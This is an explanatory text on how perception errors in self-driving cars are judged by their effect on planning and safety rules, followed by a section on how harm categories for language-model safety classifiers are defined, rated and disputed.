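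Engineers turn each principle into a formula for a particular situation. For a car following another in the same lane, the gap must be larger than

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ 2b_min − v_f² ÷ 2b_max

or larger than zero if the formula gives a negative number. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The rear car may take up to ρ seconds to respond, accelerating at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes comfortably at b_min. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. Hasuo quotes sample values of 0.3 s, 2 m/s², 4 m/s² and 8 m/s². With both cars at 50 km/h:

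- rear car while responding: 13.9 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² ≈ 4.3 m
- rear car while braking: 14.5² ÷ 8 ≈ 26.2 m
- front car while braking: 13.9² ÷ 16 ≈ 12.1 m
- required gap: 4.3 + 26.2 − 12.1 = 18.4 m

Hasuo proves that a rear car that starts with this gap and responds in this way can't hit the front car. The gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so it is enough to check those two moments. The proof assumes that the front car stays within the stated limits, which rules out, for example, an impact that stops it suddenly. It also assumes that the rear car has the correct values for the gap and both speeds.

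### When the perceived scene permits too much

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues dropped the assumption of perfect perception in *PURSS* (2020), short for perceptual-uncertainty-aware RSS. As Hoss and colleagues describe its test, a perception error is potentially dangerous if RSS permits an action in the perceived scene that it does not permit in the true scene.

The table applies the test to three errors of 3 m, with the required gap of 18.4 m.

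| True gap | Perceived gap | Permitted in the true scene | Permitted in the perceived scene | Potentially dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m | 25 m | Continue or brake | Continue or brake | No |
| 17 m | 20 m | Brake | Continue or brake | Yes |
| 20 m | 17 m | Continue or brake | Brake | No |

A requirement that limits distance error to 2 m would reject all three, although only one could cause the car to follow too closely.

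The error in the last row makes the car brake unnecessarily. The original RSS paper counts such an error as a "safety-critical ghost" because sudden braking can be dangerous. The error passes the PURSS test, so a developer who uses the test needs a separate limit on ghost braking, like the one in SMIRK's safety case.

Perception often produces a range of possible distances. Suppose it estimates with 95% confidence that a man standing in the lane is between 29 m and 31 m ahead. Setting the front speed to zero in the RSS formula gives a required gap of 30.5 m, so the car could continue if he were 31 m away but would have to brake if he were 29 m away. PURSS permits only actions that are safe at every distance in the range, so the car brakes. As with credible sets of classes, the chosen action is safe at least 95% of the time, provided the confidence is calibrated.

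A safety case needs far more than 95%, and widening the range to get there makes the car more hesitant. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) instead choose an acceptable risk first, then calculate a safety margin around the car so that the probability of the margin being too small stays below that risk.

Each of these tests covers a single moment. In 2021, Hoss and colleagues knew of no work that extended RSS's ghosts and misses to several time steps, and none that demonstrated them on real data. An error that doesn't affect the plan now can still affect it a second later. For example, if the detector misses a pedestrian while she is far from the lane, the tracker has fewer positions to estimate her speed from when she approaches the lane.

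### Putting a price on a confusion

The PURSS test gives a yes or a no, but some errors are much worse than others. Hoss and colleagues describe an earlier measure by Salay and others, called incurred severity:

incurred severity = worst outcome of the action chosen for the perceived scene − worst outcome of the action chosen for the true scene

Salay's group applied it to confusions between types of road user. If the software correctly identifies a pedestrian, the two actions are the same and the incurred severity is zero. If the software labels her a cyclist and the planner is less cautious around cyclists, the severity is probably positive.

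Suppose a planner slows to 30 km/h for a pedestrian at the kerb but passes cyclists at 50 km/h. In the worst case, the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of the car, which reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². From 30 km/h the car stops in 10 m. If perception mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist, the car is travelling at 50 km/h and hits her at about 35 km/h, which is the error's incurred severity measured as impact speed. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian delays the car but doesn't make a collision more severe. A standard classification score counts each of these mistakes as one error.

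The result depends on how bad the worst case is. When the woman steps out only 5 m ahead, the car hits her at 28 km/h if it classifies her correctly and at 50 km/h if it misclassifies her. Both outcomes are worse than before, but the incurred severity falls from 35 to 22 km/h. The measure counts only the harm that correct perception would have prevented, so it can rank perception errors but can't show whether the car is safe.

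This approach also requires the planner's rules for every case. Salay's group left missed objects and wrong positions for later work. Converting severity into risk would also require knowing how often each situation occurs on the road.

### Comparing decisions with a real planner

In 2020, Philion, Kar and Fidler replaced written rules with a planner, a network trained to imitate the human drivers in a dataset. Hoss and colleagues explain that the planner receives each scene twice, once with the objects the annotators labeled and once with those the detector found. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how much the planner's probabilities for the car's next movements differ between the two.

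Simplified to two actions, the formula is

PKL = p_brake × ln(p_brake ÷ q_brake) + p_keep × ln(p_keep ÷ q_keep)

where p stands for the probabilities with the annotated objects and q for those with the detected ones. If the planner would brake with a probability of 0.9 given the true scene, but only 0.2 after the detector misses a pedestrian, the score is 1.15. If missing a car parked on the far side of the road lowers the probability only from 0.9 to 0.88, the score is 0.002.

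The score reflects how much a decision changes, whether or not the change is dangerous. Suppose the planner would brake with probability 0.1 and a ghost detection raises this to 0.8. The score is 1.15, the same as for the missed pedestrian.

Philion and colleagues also placed false objects on a grid to see where the planner reacted to them. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use hypothetical objects while the car is driving, to decide which parts of the camera image deserve a closer look. The software first runs a detector on a low-resolution copy of the image, and the planner chooses an action. It then tests where one more object would change that action. If S is the set of detected objects and π(S) the planner's action, the sensitive places are

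Z(S) = {x : π(S + an object at x) ≠ π(S)}

The software runs a detector at higher resolution on those places and on the detections that justify the current action. It repeats this until the action stops changing.

Their main planner is a braking controller that can keep the car's speed, slow down or brake hard. It considers objects up to 80 m ahead and within 1.2 m of the centerline of the car's path, and calculates the deceleration needed to stop before reaching them. It slows down if that deceleration is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². At 50 km/h, stopping before a stationary object 80 m ahead takes 1.2 m/s², so the whole 80 m is sensitive while the car keeps its speed. Once the car is slowing down, only an object within about 28 m would change the action. During hard braking no place is sensitive, because the controller has no stronger response.

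Pham and colleagues proved that for this kind of controller, and for planners that choose from a fixed list of trajectories, the method gives the same action as examining the whole image at the higher resolution. One condition is that objects that don't affect the action individually must not affect it together. A planner that slows for a crowd at the kerb but not for one person would violate this condition. Two other conditions, on how the detector behaves on parts of an image, hold only approximately for real images.

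On three driving datasets, the method matched the action chosen from the whole image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. But most frames require no braking, and the action chosen from the whole image can itself be wrong. Of the episodes that required braking according to the annotations, the method braked in 67%, 78% and 49% on the three datasets, compared with 69%, 82% and 52% when the whole image was used.

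The method was also better at finding missed vehicles than missed people. It found 41% to 75% of the objects that required braking and that the low-resolution detector had missed, depending on the dataset, but only 24% to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists among them. In a simulator, the car had preventable collisions in 0.4% of 465 runs, compared with 1.1% when it examined the whole image. That is about two collisions compared with five, too few to show a difference. The method did reduce unnecessary hard braking from 4.0 to 3.1 times per run.

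### A class defined by what the car must do

If only the car's action matters, developers can also define classes by action. In the slides *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki sorts objects by whether the car may continue, must stop or should follow. His sample requirements become looser as the classes become finer.

| Question for perception | What depends on it | Sample requirement |
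|---|---|---|
| Is something obstructing the lane ahead? | Whether the car may continue | Correct answer and distance within 5 cm, at a risk level of 10⁻⁹, all the time |
| Is it a vehicle ahead or a static obstruction? | Whether the car follows or stops | Correct answer, distance within 25 cm and speed within 0.5 m/s, at a risk level of 10⁻⁴, 90% of the time |

When the software can't tell which kind of obstruction it has found, it reports only "obstruction", and the car takes an action that is safe for either kind. Czarnecki doesn't state whether the risk levels apply per decision or per hour, but a real requirement would need to specify this. He also concludes in the slides that nobody can yet show machine learning to be reliable enough for collision avoidance, though it helps to reduce risk further ahead.

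This scheme doesn't use the word "pedestrian". A developer could add it by defining a pedestrian as anyone who may step into the lane from a standstill and to whom the car must give way at a crossing. A hoverboard rider who can stop and turn within a metre meets the first condition, while a powered wheelchair user may meet only the second. The definition therefore splits into two classes, one for movement and one for priority. The same split resolves disagreements between annotators who have different purposes in mind.

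With classes defined this way, an image alone doesn't determine a pedestrian's class. A woman on the far pavement is an obstruction for a car turning into her street but not for one driving straight on. Annotators could record her position, speed and appearance, and software could work out her class for each route. If annotators have to choose the car's action themselves, they also need a rule for choosing it, since the reviewers of *CoLT-Drive* often disagreed about how strongly a car should respond.

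Classes defined by how the car must respond may also be harder to learn from images. A fallen tree, a parked lorry and a man lying in the road all require the car to stop, but they look very different.

### When the planner changes or is wrong

A requirement that depends on the planner changes when the planner does, so a supplier's detector could stop meeting its requirement without any change to the detector. Pham and colleagues tested this dependence with a controller that follows a curved path. The controller matched the action from the whole image in 94.6% to 97.1% of frames when given the sensitive places calculated for a straight path, and in 97.1% to 98.5% when given its own. Hoss and colleagues point out that if engineers derive perception scores from simulations of the whole car, they must recalculate the scores after even a minor update to the driving software.

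Mori and colleagues avoid this by assuming only what any acceptable planner must do, such as obeying traffic law and the limits of physics. PURSS assumes only that the planner obeys RSS. Engineers can also fix the permitted perception errors in a contract between the two modules. The dissertation *Between environmental perception and decision-making* similarly tests an object detector separately, against requirements worked out beforehand. However, a requirement that must hold for every acceptable planner lets engineers dismiss fewer errors as harmless, as the 227 m figure for a lorry on the motorway shows. A developer who controls both modules could use its own planner to decide which errors to fix first, and a planner-independent rule to decide whether the detector passes.

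A faulty planner can also hide faulty perception. The software in the Tempe crash ignored objects of class "other" unless they were directly in the car's path. While the woman was in the next lane and would have been classed as "other", missing her would not have changed the planner's actions, so a score based on that planner would have recorded no error. The braking controller in the 2026 experiments has a similar gap. A pedestrian at the kerb 3 m from the middle of the car's path is outside its corridor, so missing her does not change its braking, although she could walk into the corridor in 1.3 s. A planner that imitates human drivers may react weakly to wheelchair users if few appear in its training data, which would make missing them look harmless.

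Even an extremely cautious planner distorts the score, because if a car never exceeds walking pace, almost no perception error is dangerous and a poor detector passes. Judging the errors against RSS instead of the car's own planner avoids this problem, but RSS may also be too cautious. Czarnecki notes that it makes cars drive more conservatively than people do, for instance when merging. A team can also measure recall for everyone inside a perception zone, a measure that doesn't depend on how the planner reacts to them.

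Traffic law is harder to accommodate because a car's duties at a crossing can depend on whether someone is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Developers can add such duties to the conditions for permitting an action, as Mori and colleagues did with the German rule against impeding others. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist at a crossing then counts as an error even if there is no risk of collision, but it may not count on a road where the car would treat both alike.

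Judging perception errors by their effect on the planner reduces the number of places where the car has to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, but it doesn't define either word. Someone still has to decide whether the car must stop at a crossing for a woman who has one foot on a pedal of her bicycle and is pushing off the ground with the other.

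## Error bounds for the whole control loop, and driving models without labelled objects

When engineers check an action against a safe-distance rule, they evaluate a perception error at a single moment. But a car steers and brakes many times a second, and each action changes what its camera records next, so a small error can grow or die out. To prove that the car stays safe, engineers have to track errors through the whole control loop.

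Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois use perception contracts, which state, for every true position of the vehicle, which estimates of that position the perception function may output. The vehicle must stay safe whenever all its estimates are permitted, and the perception function must output only permitted estimates. Engineers can prove the first condition but can only test the second, because nobody can list every image a camera might record from a given position.

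### A contract for keeping in lane

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built such a contract for a simulated electric vehicle driving at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) in a lane 4 m wide. A neural network, LaneNet, finds the lane markings in the camera image. Further software turns them into the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, and the steering rule uses both:

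steering angle = angle to the lane + arctan(0.45 × distance from the centre ÷ speed)

The researchers started from the states the car must never reach, those more than 2 m from the centre. They combined distance and angle into one tracking error and required that this error never grow. With perfect perception, the steering rule meets that requirement. They then calculated how wrong the estimates could be before the steering broke this requirement.

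Suppose the car is 1 m left of the lane's centre and pointing straight along the lane, and perception estimates its angle correctly. The rule steers about 9° to the right. It still steers right if perception places the car anywhere left of the centre, so the estimated position can be up to 1 m too far to the right. This tolerance shrinks to 10 cm when the car is 10 cm left of the centre, and to zero at the centre. The published bounds are tighter because each covers errors in distance and angle together and has to hold throughout a region of positions and angles.

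Hsieh and colleagues divided the positions and angles into as many as 160 regions and collected at least 300 images for each. With the finest division, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates fell within the bound in several regions. Almost none did near the lane centre, but this matters little because a car there is in no danger. When they required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, the low scores near the centre disappeared, but those where the car was far from the centre and pointing away from it remained.

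The researchers also replaced LaneNet with the contract in the program code and used a verification tool to prove that the steering code preserves the requirement for every estimate within the bounds. The proof does not cover LaneNet, some of whose estimates fall outside the bounds.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, replaced the circular bounds with logical conditions that fit the network's errors more closely. They also found that checking perception against a contract can catch errors that watching whether the car stays in its lane would miss. In one image, the car was in the rightmost of three lanes and heading towards the middle one, but LaneNet found only two lanes, so the software placed the car in the left lane and held its course. This error would have broken the safety requirement only at higher speed, but the contract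 rejects the estimate at either speed.

### A landing, and what 92.4% proves

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the method to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Their algorithm calculates every position the aircraft could reach under the contract. If any lie outside the approach corridor, it divides the starting positions more finely, drops some lighting conditions and recalculates. After 12 rounds it had a contract that keeps every landing inside the corridor. Of about 40,000 estimates, 92.4% met this contract.

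The excluded conditions help to draft the ODD. They included dim light, as expected, but also some nearly normal light in which the sun's glare made the runway too bright for the software to find its markings. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) develops the method further for drafting ODDs.

The researchers then simulated 30 landings in the remaining conditions, and all 30 stayed in the corridor. Of ten simulated in the excluded conditions, eight left it. In the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates met the contract, which leaves about 14 violations per landing. The proof guarantees safety if there are no violations, so the evidence that these landings were safe comes from the simulations. The percentage also depends on the images sampled, so it can change if the light on a real approach is different.

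### Correcting an estimate while the car is driving

A moving car has no access to its true position, so it can't check its estimates against a contract. It can use the contract in reverse to work out which true positions could have produced an estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trained a model to give the possible error for each perceived value, so that the controller could allow for it.

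*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) adds the rule that the car should act on the most dangerous of the possible positions. If the detector puts the vehicle ahead at 30 m, but the true distance could be anything from 24 m to 33 m, the car drives as if the distance were 24 m.

They tested this in a simulator with a car following another vehicle, in 54 scenarios that combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With the learned perception, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%), and the journeys took only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true position was sometimes outside the model's set of possible positions. On separate test data, the set contained the true position 91.2% of the time.

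The 45 unsafe scenarios were exactly those in rain or fog, which the researchers had deliberately made severe, so 73% is not an estimate for ordinary driving. A rule that always assumes the worst also needs a narrow set of possible distances. If they ran from 5 m to 60 m, the car would brake for almost everything.

### From a confusion matrix to the chance of stopping

A detector that chooses between "pedestrian" and "empty crossing" is either right or wrong, whereas an estimated distance can be slightly wrong. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray start from the detector's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each answer in each actual situation. They combine this matrix with the controller to form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. They then use the chain to calculate the probability that the car obeys a formal rule such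 as "stop for the pedestrian".

Here is a small example with invented figures:

| Detector's output | Pedestrian at the crossing | Crossing empty |
|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "Empty" | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Suppose the car has three speeds (fast, slow and stopped) and approaches fast. Each "pedestrian" output slows it by one step and each "empty" output speeds it up by one step, but once it has stopped it waits. It therefore stops only after two "pedestrian" outputs in a row.

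If the car has time for two decisions before the crossing, it stops for a pedestrian with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With three decisions, the detector can also miss her once and then find her twice, which raises the probability to 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891. The probability is 0.972 with four decisions and 0.996 with six. At an empty crossing, the probability of a needless stop in four decisions is about 0.7%. A recall of 0.9 can therefore be far too low or nearly good enough, depending on how early the detector starts to look.

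These figures are calculated as if errors in successive images were independent. Misses usually have a common cause, so extra decisions help less than calculated.

### Someone must still say what the distance is measured to

A contract limits the difference between an estimate and the true value. A simulator provides the true value, but on a real road people have to define it. For example, roadworks can leave yellow lines beside the old white ones, so the "distance from the lane centre" depends on which pair of lines counts.

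The same happens with pedestrians. Suppose a contract allows an error of 0.5 m, and a woman crosses the road pushing a pram whose front is 1 m ahead of her. A perfect estimate of her position meets the contract, yet the pram reaches the car's path before she does. Someone also has to decide which objects the contract covers, a question that the cases above, with lanes, runways and vehicles ahead, mostly avoid. The same decision determines who belongs in the pedestrian column of the confusion matrix.

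### Models that go from cameras to a path

Some developers remove the object list. In *GGDriver*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model that takes images from four cameras, together with the car's speed, acceleration and driving command, and proposes 64 paths for the next few seconds. It then scores each path and outputs the highest-scoring one. The network learns from the paths that expert drivers took and from scores for its own proposals, and it is given no boxes, maps or semantic labels during training.

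*GGDriver* also projects a 3 m wide corridor along each proposed path into the camera views, and the model uses the detailed image data there to adjust and score the path. When the researchers gave each path the same amount of detailed image data from random places instead, the model did worse than with none.

*Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes VeteranAD, which also goes from cameras to a path but learns to output boxes and a map as intermediate steps. The table compares both models with UniAD, a well-known 2023 planner that also trains on labels. NAVSIM scores planned paths on real recordings, and in Bench2Drive the model drives 220 short routes in a simulator.

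| Model | Object and map labels in training | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 83.4 | 16.4% |
| VeteranAD | Yes | 90.2 | 33.9% |
| GGDriver | No | 94.2 | 45.0% |

Human drivers score 94.8 on NAVSIM. On a third benchmark, of rare situations from Waymo's recordings, GGDriver scored 8.11 on a scale from 4 to 10, the best of the ten methods compared. It also scored best in the scenes with pedestrians, at 8.10. The table shows that a planner can do without labelled objects, but it doesn't show that removing them caused the improvement, because the models differ in much more than their labels.

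Sun and colleagues argue that labels are expensive, tie a model to one dataset's sensors and categories, and train it on what an annotator chose to mark instead of what the planner needs. The way nuScenes labels bicycle racks and wheelchair users supports the last point, since neither choice had anything to do with how a car should drive.

But human choices also affect a model trained without labelled objects. On NAVSIM, GGDriver trains on scores from the benchmark's own evaluation code, which uses annotated boxes and maps to check paths for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. If the annotators left out a person, the code doesn't penalize a path straight through that person. On the Waymo benchmark, the scores depend on which paths human raters preferred. A model that imitates drivers also learns little about people drivers rarely meet.

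### What a pedestrian requirement can attach to

When a driving model has no "pedestrian" output to test, engineers can state the requirement as an outcome. For example, when a person steps off the kerb 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car must stop before reaching them. This works for any model and tests what matters, which is whether the car hits the person. The choice of who steps off the kerb in the test scenarios then defines "pedestrian". If a car passes 300 independent runs of a scenario without a failure, its failure rate in that scenario is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That bound does not cover wheelchair users if every person in the runs was walking.

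Engineers can also attach the requirement to an auxiliary output, such as VeteranAD's boxes, and measure recall as usual. But VeteranAD's planner uses information directly from the images as well as the distances to the boxes, so it could avoid a person it never boxed or drive towards one it boxed correctly. Engineers could test how much a box matters by removing it and recording whether the path changes.

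The third place to apply the requirement is a separate checker. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of such monitors, argues that safety-critical decisions should not rest on learned perception alone. As in Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope, a conventional obstacle detector could set the limits and reject any path that comes too close to an obstacle. The checker would also cover a weakness that Sun and colleagues acknowledge in *GGDriver*, where the model has only coarse information about anything outside all the proposed paths, such as a child on the pavement who is about to run.

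Without labelled objects, developers lose the record of each object's class and predicted path. After the crash in Tempe, investigators could use that record to trace the software's wrong predictions about the woman. A log from GGDriver could contain the proposed paths, their scores and the parts of the image used for each. An investigator could see that the model gave the highest score to a path through a person, but not whether it had failed to detect her or had predicted that she would stop.

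The loss also affects testing before a crash. Engineers can calculate a detector's recall for wheelchair users from stored images overnight. For a model that outputs only a path, they have to build scenarios that include wheelchair users and rerun them after every retraining, because there is no separate pedestrian detector whose earlier results still apply.

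## Harm categories for language-model classifiers

Chatbot developers also have to sort things into categories that nobody can fully define. Alongside the chatbot, many run a harm classifier, which reads a user's message (the prompt) or the chatbot's reply and decides whether it falls under a category such as hate, self-harm or dangerous advice. The developer's software can then block the text, pass it to a human reviewer or let it through. "Hate" and "dangerous" have clear cases and doubtful ones, as "vehicle" does in Hart's rule against vehicles in the park.

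Clear cases of harm are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found self-harm in only 0.04% of the prompts sampled from OpenAI's users. In a million prompts, that would be 400 cases. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would raise 360 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If another 0.1% of prompts were borderline, they would outnumber the clear cases by more than two to one, so the results would depend heavily on whether the definition counts them as self-harm.

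### How developers write the definition

Markov and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy, which has five categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three have levels of severity. The levels for violence run from neutral depictions in context, which OpenAI did not count as undesired, through threats and support for violence, to extremely graphic violence. "I will kill you" counts as violence, though Markov and colleagues note that it may be unobjectionable in fiction. Annotators applied these definitions to thousands of texts, and the classifier learned from their labels without receiving the definitions.

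In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) put the category definitions in the classifier's input. The classifier receives a list of categories with descriptions, then the conversation, and outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories. To train it to follow the list, they deleted the violated categories from the list in some harmful training examples and changed the label to "safe". The correct label for a text therefore depends on the list.

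Llama Guard classifies prompts and replies as separate tasks, because users usually ask for information and chatbots provide it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is criminal planning. The original version had six harm categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen for Llama Guard 4, and developers can rewrite the descriptions.

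AILuminate is a test for chatbots from the industry association MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazards by stating both what an acceptable reply may contain and what makes a reply unacceptable. For example, an acceptable reply may describe violent crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. Human annotators also receive rules for edge cases, and a group of fine-tuned models applies the standard to the chatbots' replies. Version 1.1 covers English and French, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

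A newer kind of classifier accepts any written policy at run time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies to the text, and output a decision. A video-game forum could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating, and a shop could write one about fake reviews. OpenAI has also published teen safety policies as prompts that developers can use directly, so the same document defines the category and serves as the classifier's input.

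This flexibility reduces accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6% on a test that counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of several policies. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time under each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score only 48%. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than a model working from the policy alone.

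### A novelist asks about poison

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how a character in Victorian London could poison his brother without the doctor noticing. The table shows how three definitions would apply to three possible replies. Some entries extend a definition to a case its writers did not discuss.

| Reply | OpenAI, 2022 | Llama Guard 4 | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scene in which the murderer boasts of the poisoning, with no method | Allowed, as violence in context | Unclear | Acceptable |
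| A remark that Victorian poisoners often used arsenic | Allowed | Probably safe | Acceptable |
| A dose and a plan for escaping detection | Allowed, unless it counts as support for violence | Unsafe | Unacceptable |

OpenAI's taxonomy and AILuminate classify the last reply differently. The 2022 OpenAI categories cover threatening, graphic or hateful text, so they don't cover a calm set of instructions. AILuminate's rules depend on what the reply makes possible. They allow generic information that anyone could find with a search engine, but not a plan of action assembled from available facts, even when the user shows no bad intent.

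AILuminate and Llama Guard 4 treat a fictional murderer's boast differently. AILuminate's rule on narratives allows a character to encourage a crime that the chatbot itself may not encourage. Llama Guard 4's default description bars content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" violent crimes and doesn't mention fiction, so the classifier has to determine whether the boast excuses murder.

The two also differ on advice. If the novelist asks how a doctor would treat the brother, a reply that gives medical advice and warns the user to consult a professional is acceptable under AILuminate. Its annotators don't check whether the advice is correct. Llama Guard 4's default list bars specialised medical advice, with no exception for replies that include a warning.

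Definitions also change between versions. Under the original Llama Guard policy, any reply to someone who expressed an intent to harm themselves was inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive", unless it gave links to health resources. The Llama Guard 4 description doesn't include this condition, so a supportive reply without those links is no longer a violation.

### Raters who disagree, and policies with two readings

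*DICES Dataset* (2023) presents the best-known collection of conflicting safety ratings, with more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, or about 1,900 per conversation. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the raters were demographically balanced and judged five areas: harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. DICES treats their disagreements as diversity of opinion, not as errors to remove.

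That choice preserves information that a majority vote would discard. Markov and colleagues cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with paid crowd workers about hate speech. Agreement was only 14%, mostly because the workers did not flag texts that the researchers considered hateful. If three of ten raters belong to the group that a text insults, and only they recognise the insult, the majority label is "not hateful".

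The *DICES Dataset* paper says more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design. When road annotators disagree about a box, asking whether it contains a real human helps them find the cause. But it is harder to find an equally neutral question about whether a joke demeans someone.

Models that work from the same written rule disagree as well. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked whether chatbot replies complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. But unanimity is a demanding standard. Five models that each independently had an 87% chance of answering "complies" would be unanimous only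 about half the time. The rules that produced the most disagreement were also very vague, such as one requiring replies to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

He and colleagues then borrowed a remedy from courts and told all five models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or according to its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. Telling models to read a rule narrowly makes them apply the narrow reading more consistently, but someone still has to decide whether that reading is right.

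Other studies find the same problem in content policies for social media. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applied Bluesky's moderation policy. When their decisions differed, they cited different parts of the policy, and one often labelled as pornography what the other called sexual or figurative content. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and preferred the rules one model cited in 51% of them, so neither reading was clearly better. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, calls policy ambiguity a structural vulnerability of classifiers that work from written policies.

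A team can measure this ambiguity before it uses a policy. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a group of raters whether a policy permits each of a set of concrete cases, and whether it prohibits it. For each case, the score is

disagreement = 4 × *s* × (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the average answer, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted). A rater who thinks the policy neither permits nor prohibits the case counts as one half. Suppose the policy bars text that "could help people plan violence", and the case is the remark about arsenic. If 27 of 30 raters think the policy permits it and three think it doesn't, the score is 0.36. If the raters split evenly, or if all 30 find the policy silent, it is 1. The policy's overall score is the average over all the cases.

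Dong and colleagues tried this with 20 policies on campus speech, 20 real controversies and 30 people per policy. When language models played the raters, their ranking of the policies correlated moderately with the human ranking (0.48). Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked worse. On policies designed so that apparent clarity did not match actual agreement, the direct ratings produced nearly the reverse order. Readers can disagree about how to apply a policy that sounds precise, and the simplest way to find out is to try it on cases.

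### Does a third label help?

Some developers add a label between "safe" and "unsafe" because a choice between only those two hides such disputes. Nvidia's Aegis dataset uses "needs caution" for ambiguous texts. The Qwen3Guard classifiers (Qwen, 2025) use "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy.

Qwen used models rather than people to decide which texts were "controversial". It trained a strict set and a loose set on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that the strict set flagged more texts, and had both label data they had not trained on. Qwen labeled a text "controversial" when the two sets disagreed. The label therefore marks texts near the boundary that the models learned. People may disagree about some of these texts, but a text could also get the label because it is hard for the models to classify. How many texts get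 the label depends on how strict and how loose Qwen made the models.

Developers using the classifier must then decide whether to treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table shows the largest version's F1 scores on sets of English prompts. The averages for the two fixed modes are calculated here from Qwen's individual scores.

| Treatment of "controversial" | Aegis | OpenAI's 2022 set | Average of seven sets |
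|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 91.4 | 68.8 | 86.2 |
| Safe | 76.0 | 81.3 | 86.3 |
| Whichever scores higher on each set | 91.4 | 81.3 | 90.0 |

Aegis has a stricter policy than OpenAI's set, so each suits a different mode. The average of 90.0 that Qwen reports applies only if the developer knows which mode fits each set. With either mode fixed, the average falls slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival classifier. The third label helps a developer who already knows how strict the policy should be, but not one who still has to decide.

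The controversial label also replaces one boundary with two. Raters who disagreed about whether the murderer's boast was safe or unsafe can now disagree about whether it is safe or controversial. The software must still either show the reply or withhold it. When Qwen used the classifier's verdict alone as a reward for training a chatbot, it counted controversial replies as not safe.

The "controversial" label is most useful if the system handles the texts that receive it differently. Human reviewers could decide them, but if 2% of a million messages a day were controversial and each took a minute, the reviews would take about 333 hours a day. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that systems should manage ambiguity instead of hiding it behind a single answer, and describes a pipeline that checks each text against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdict changes with the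 paraphrase, the policy's author knows which wording to repair.

### What carries over from the road

In both fields, the written guideline is the specification, and gaps in it lead to inconsistent labels. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions made annotators rely on their own judgement, which made the classifier harder to train. They held regular sessions to discuss edge cases and then rewrote the instructions, much as the annotators and engineers in Peng and colleagues' braking example would do in their weekly calls.

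Scores for both harm classifiers and driving perception models depend on whose definition was used to label the test set. The harm classifier WildGuard has an F1 score of 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI's set. Drivable-space networks have the same problem when they are trained on one dataset's labels and tested on another's.

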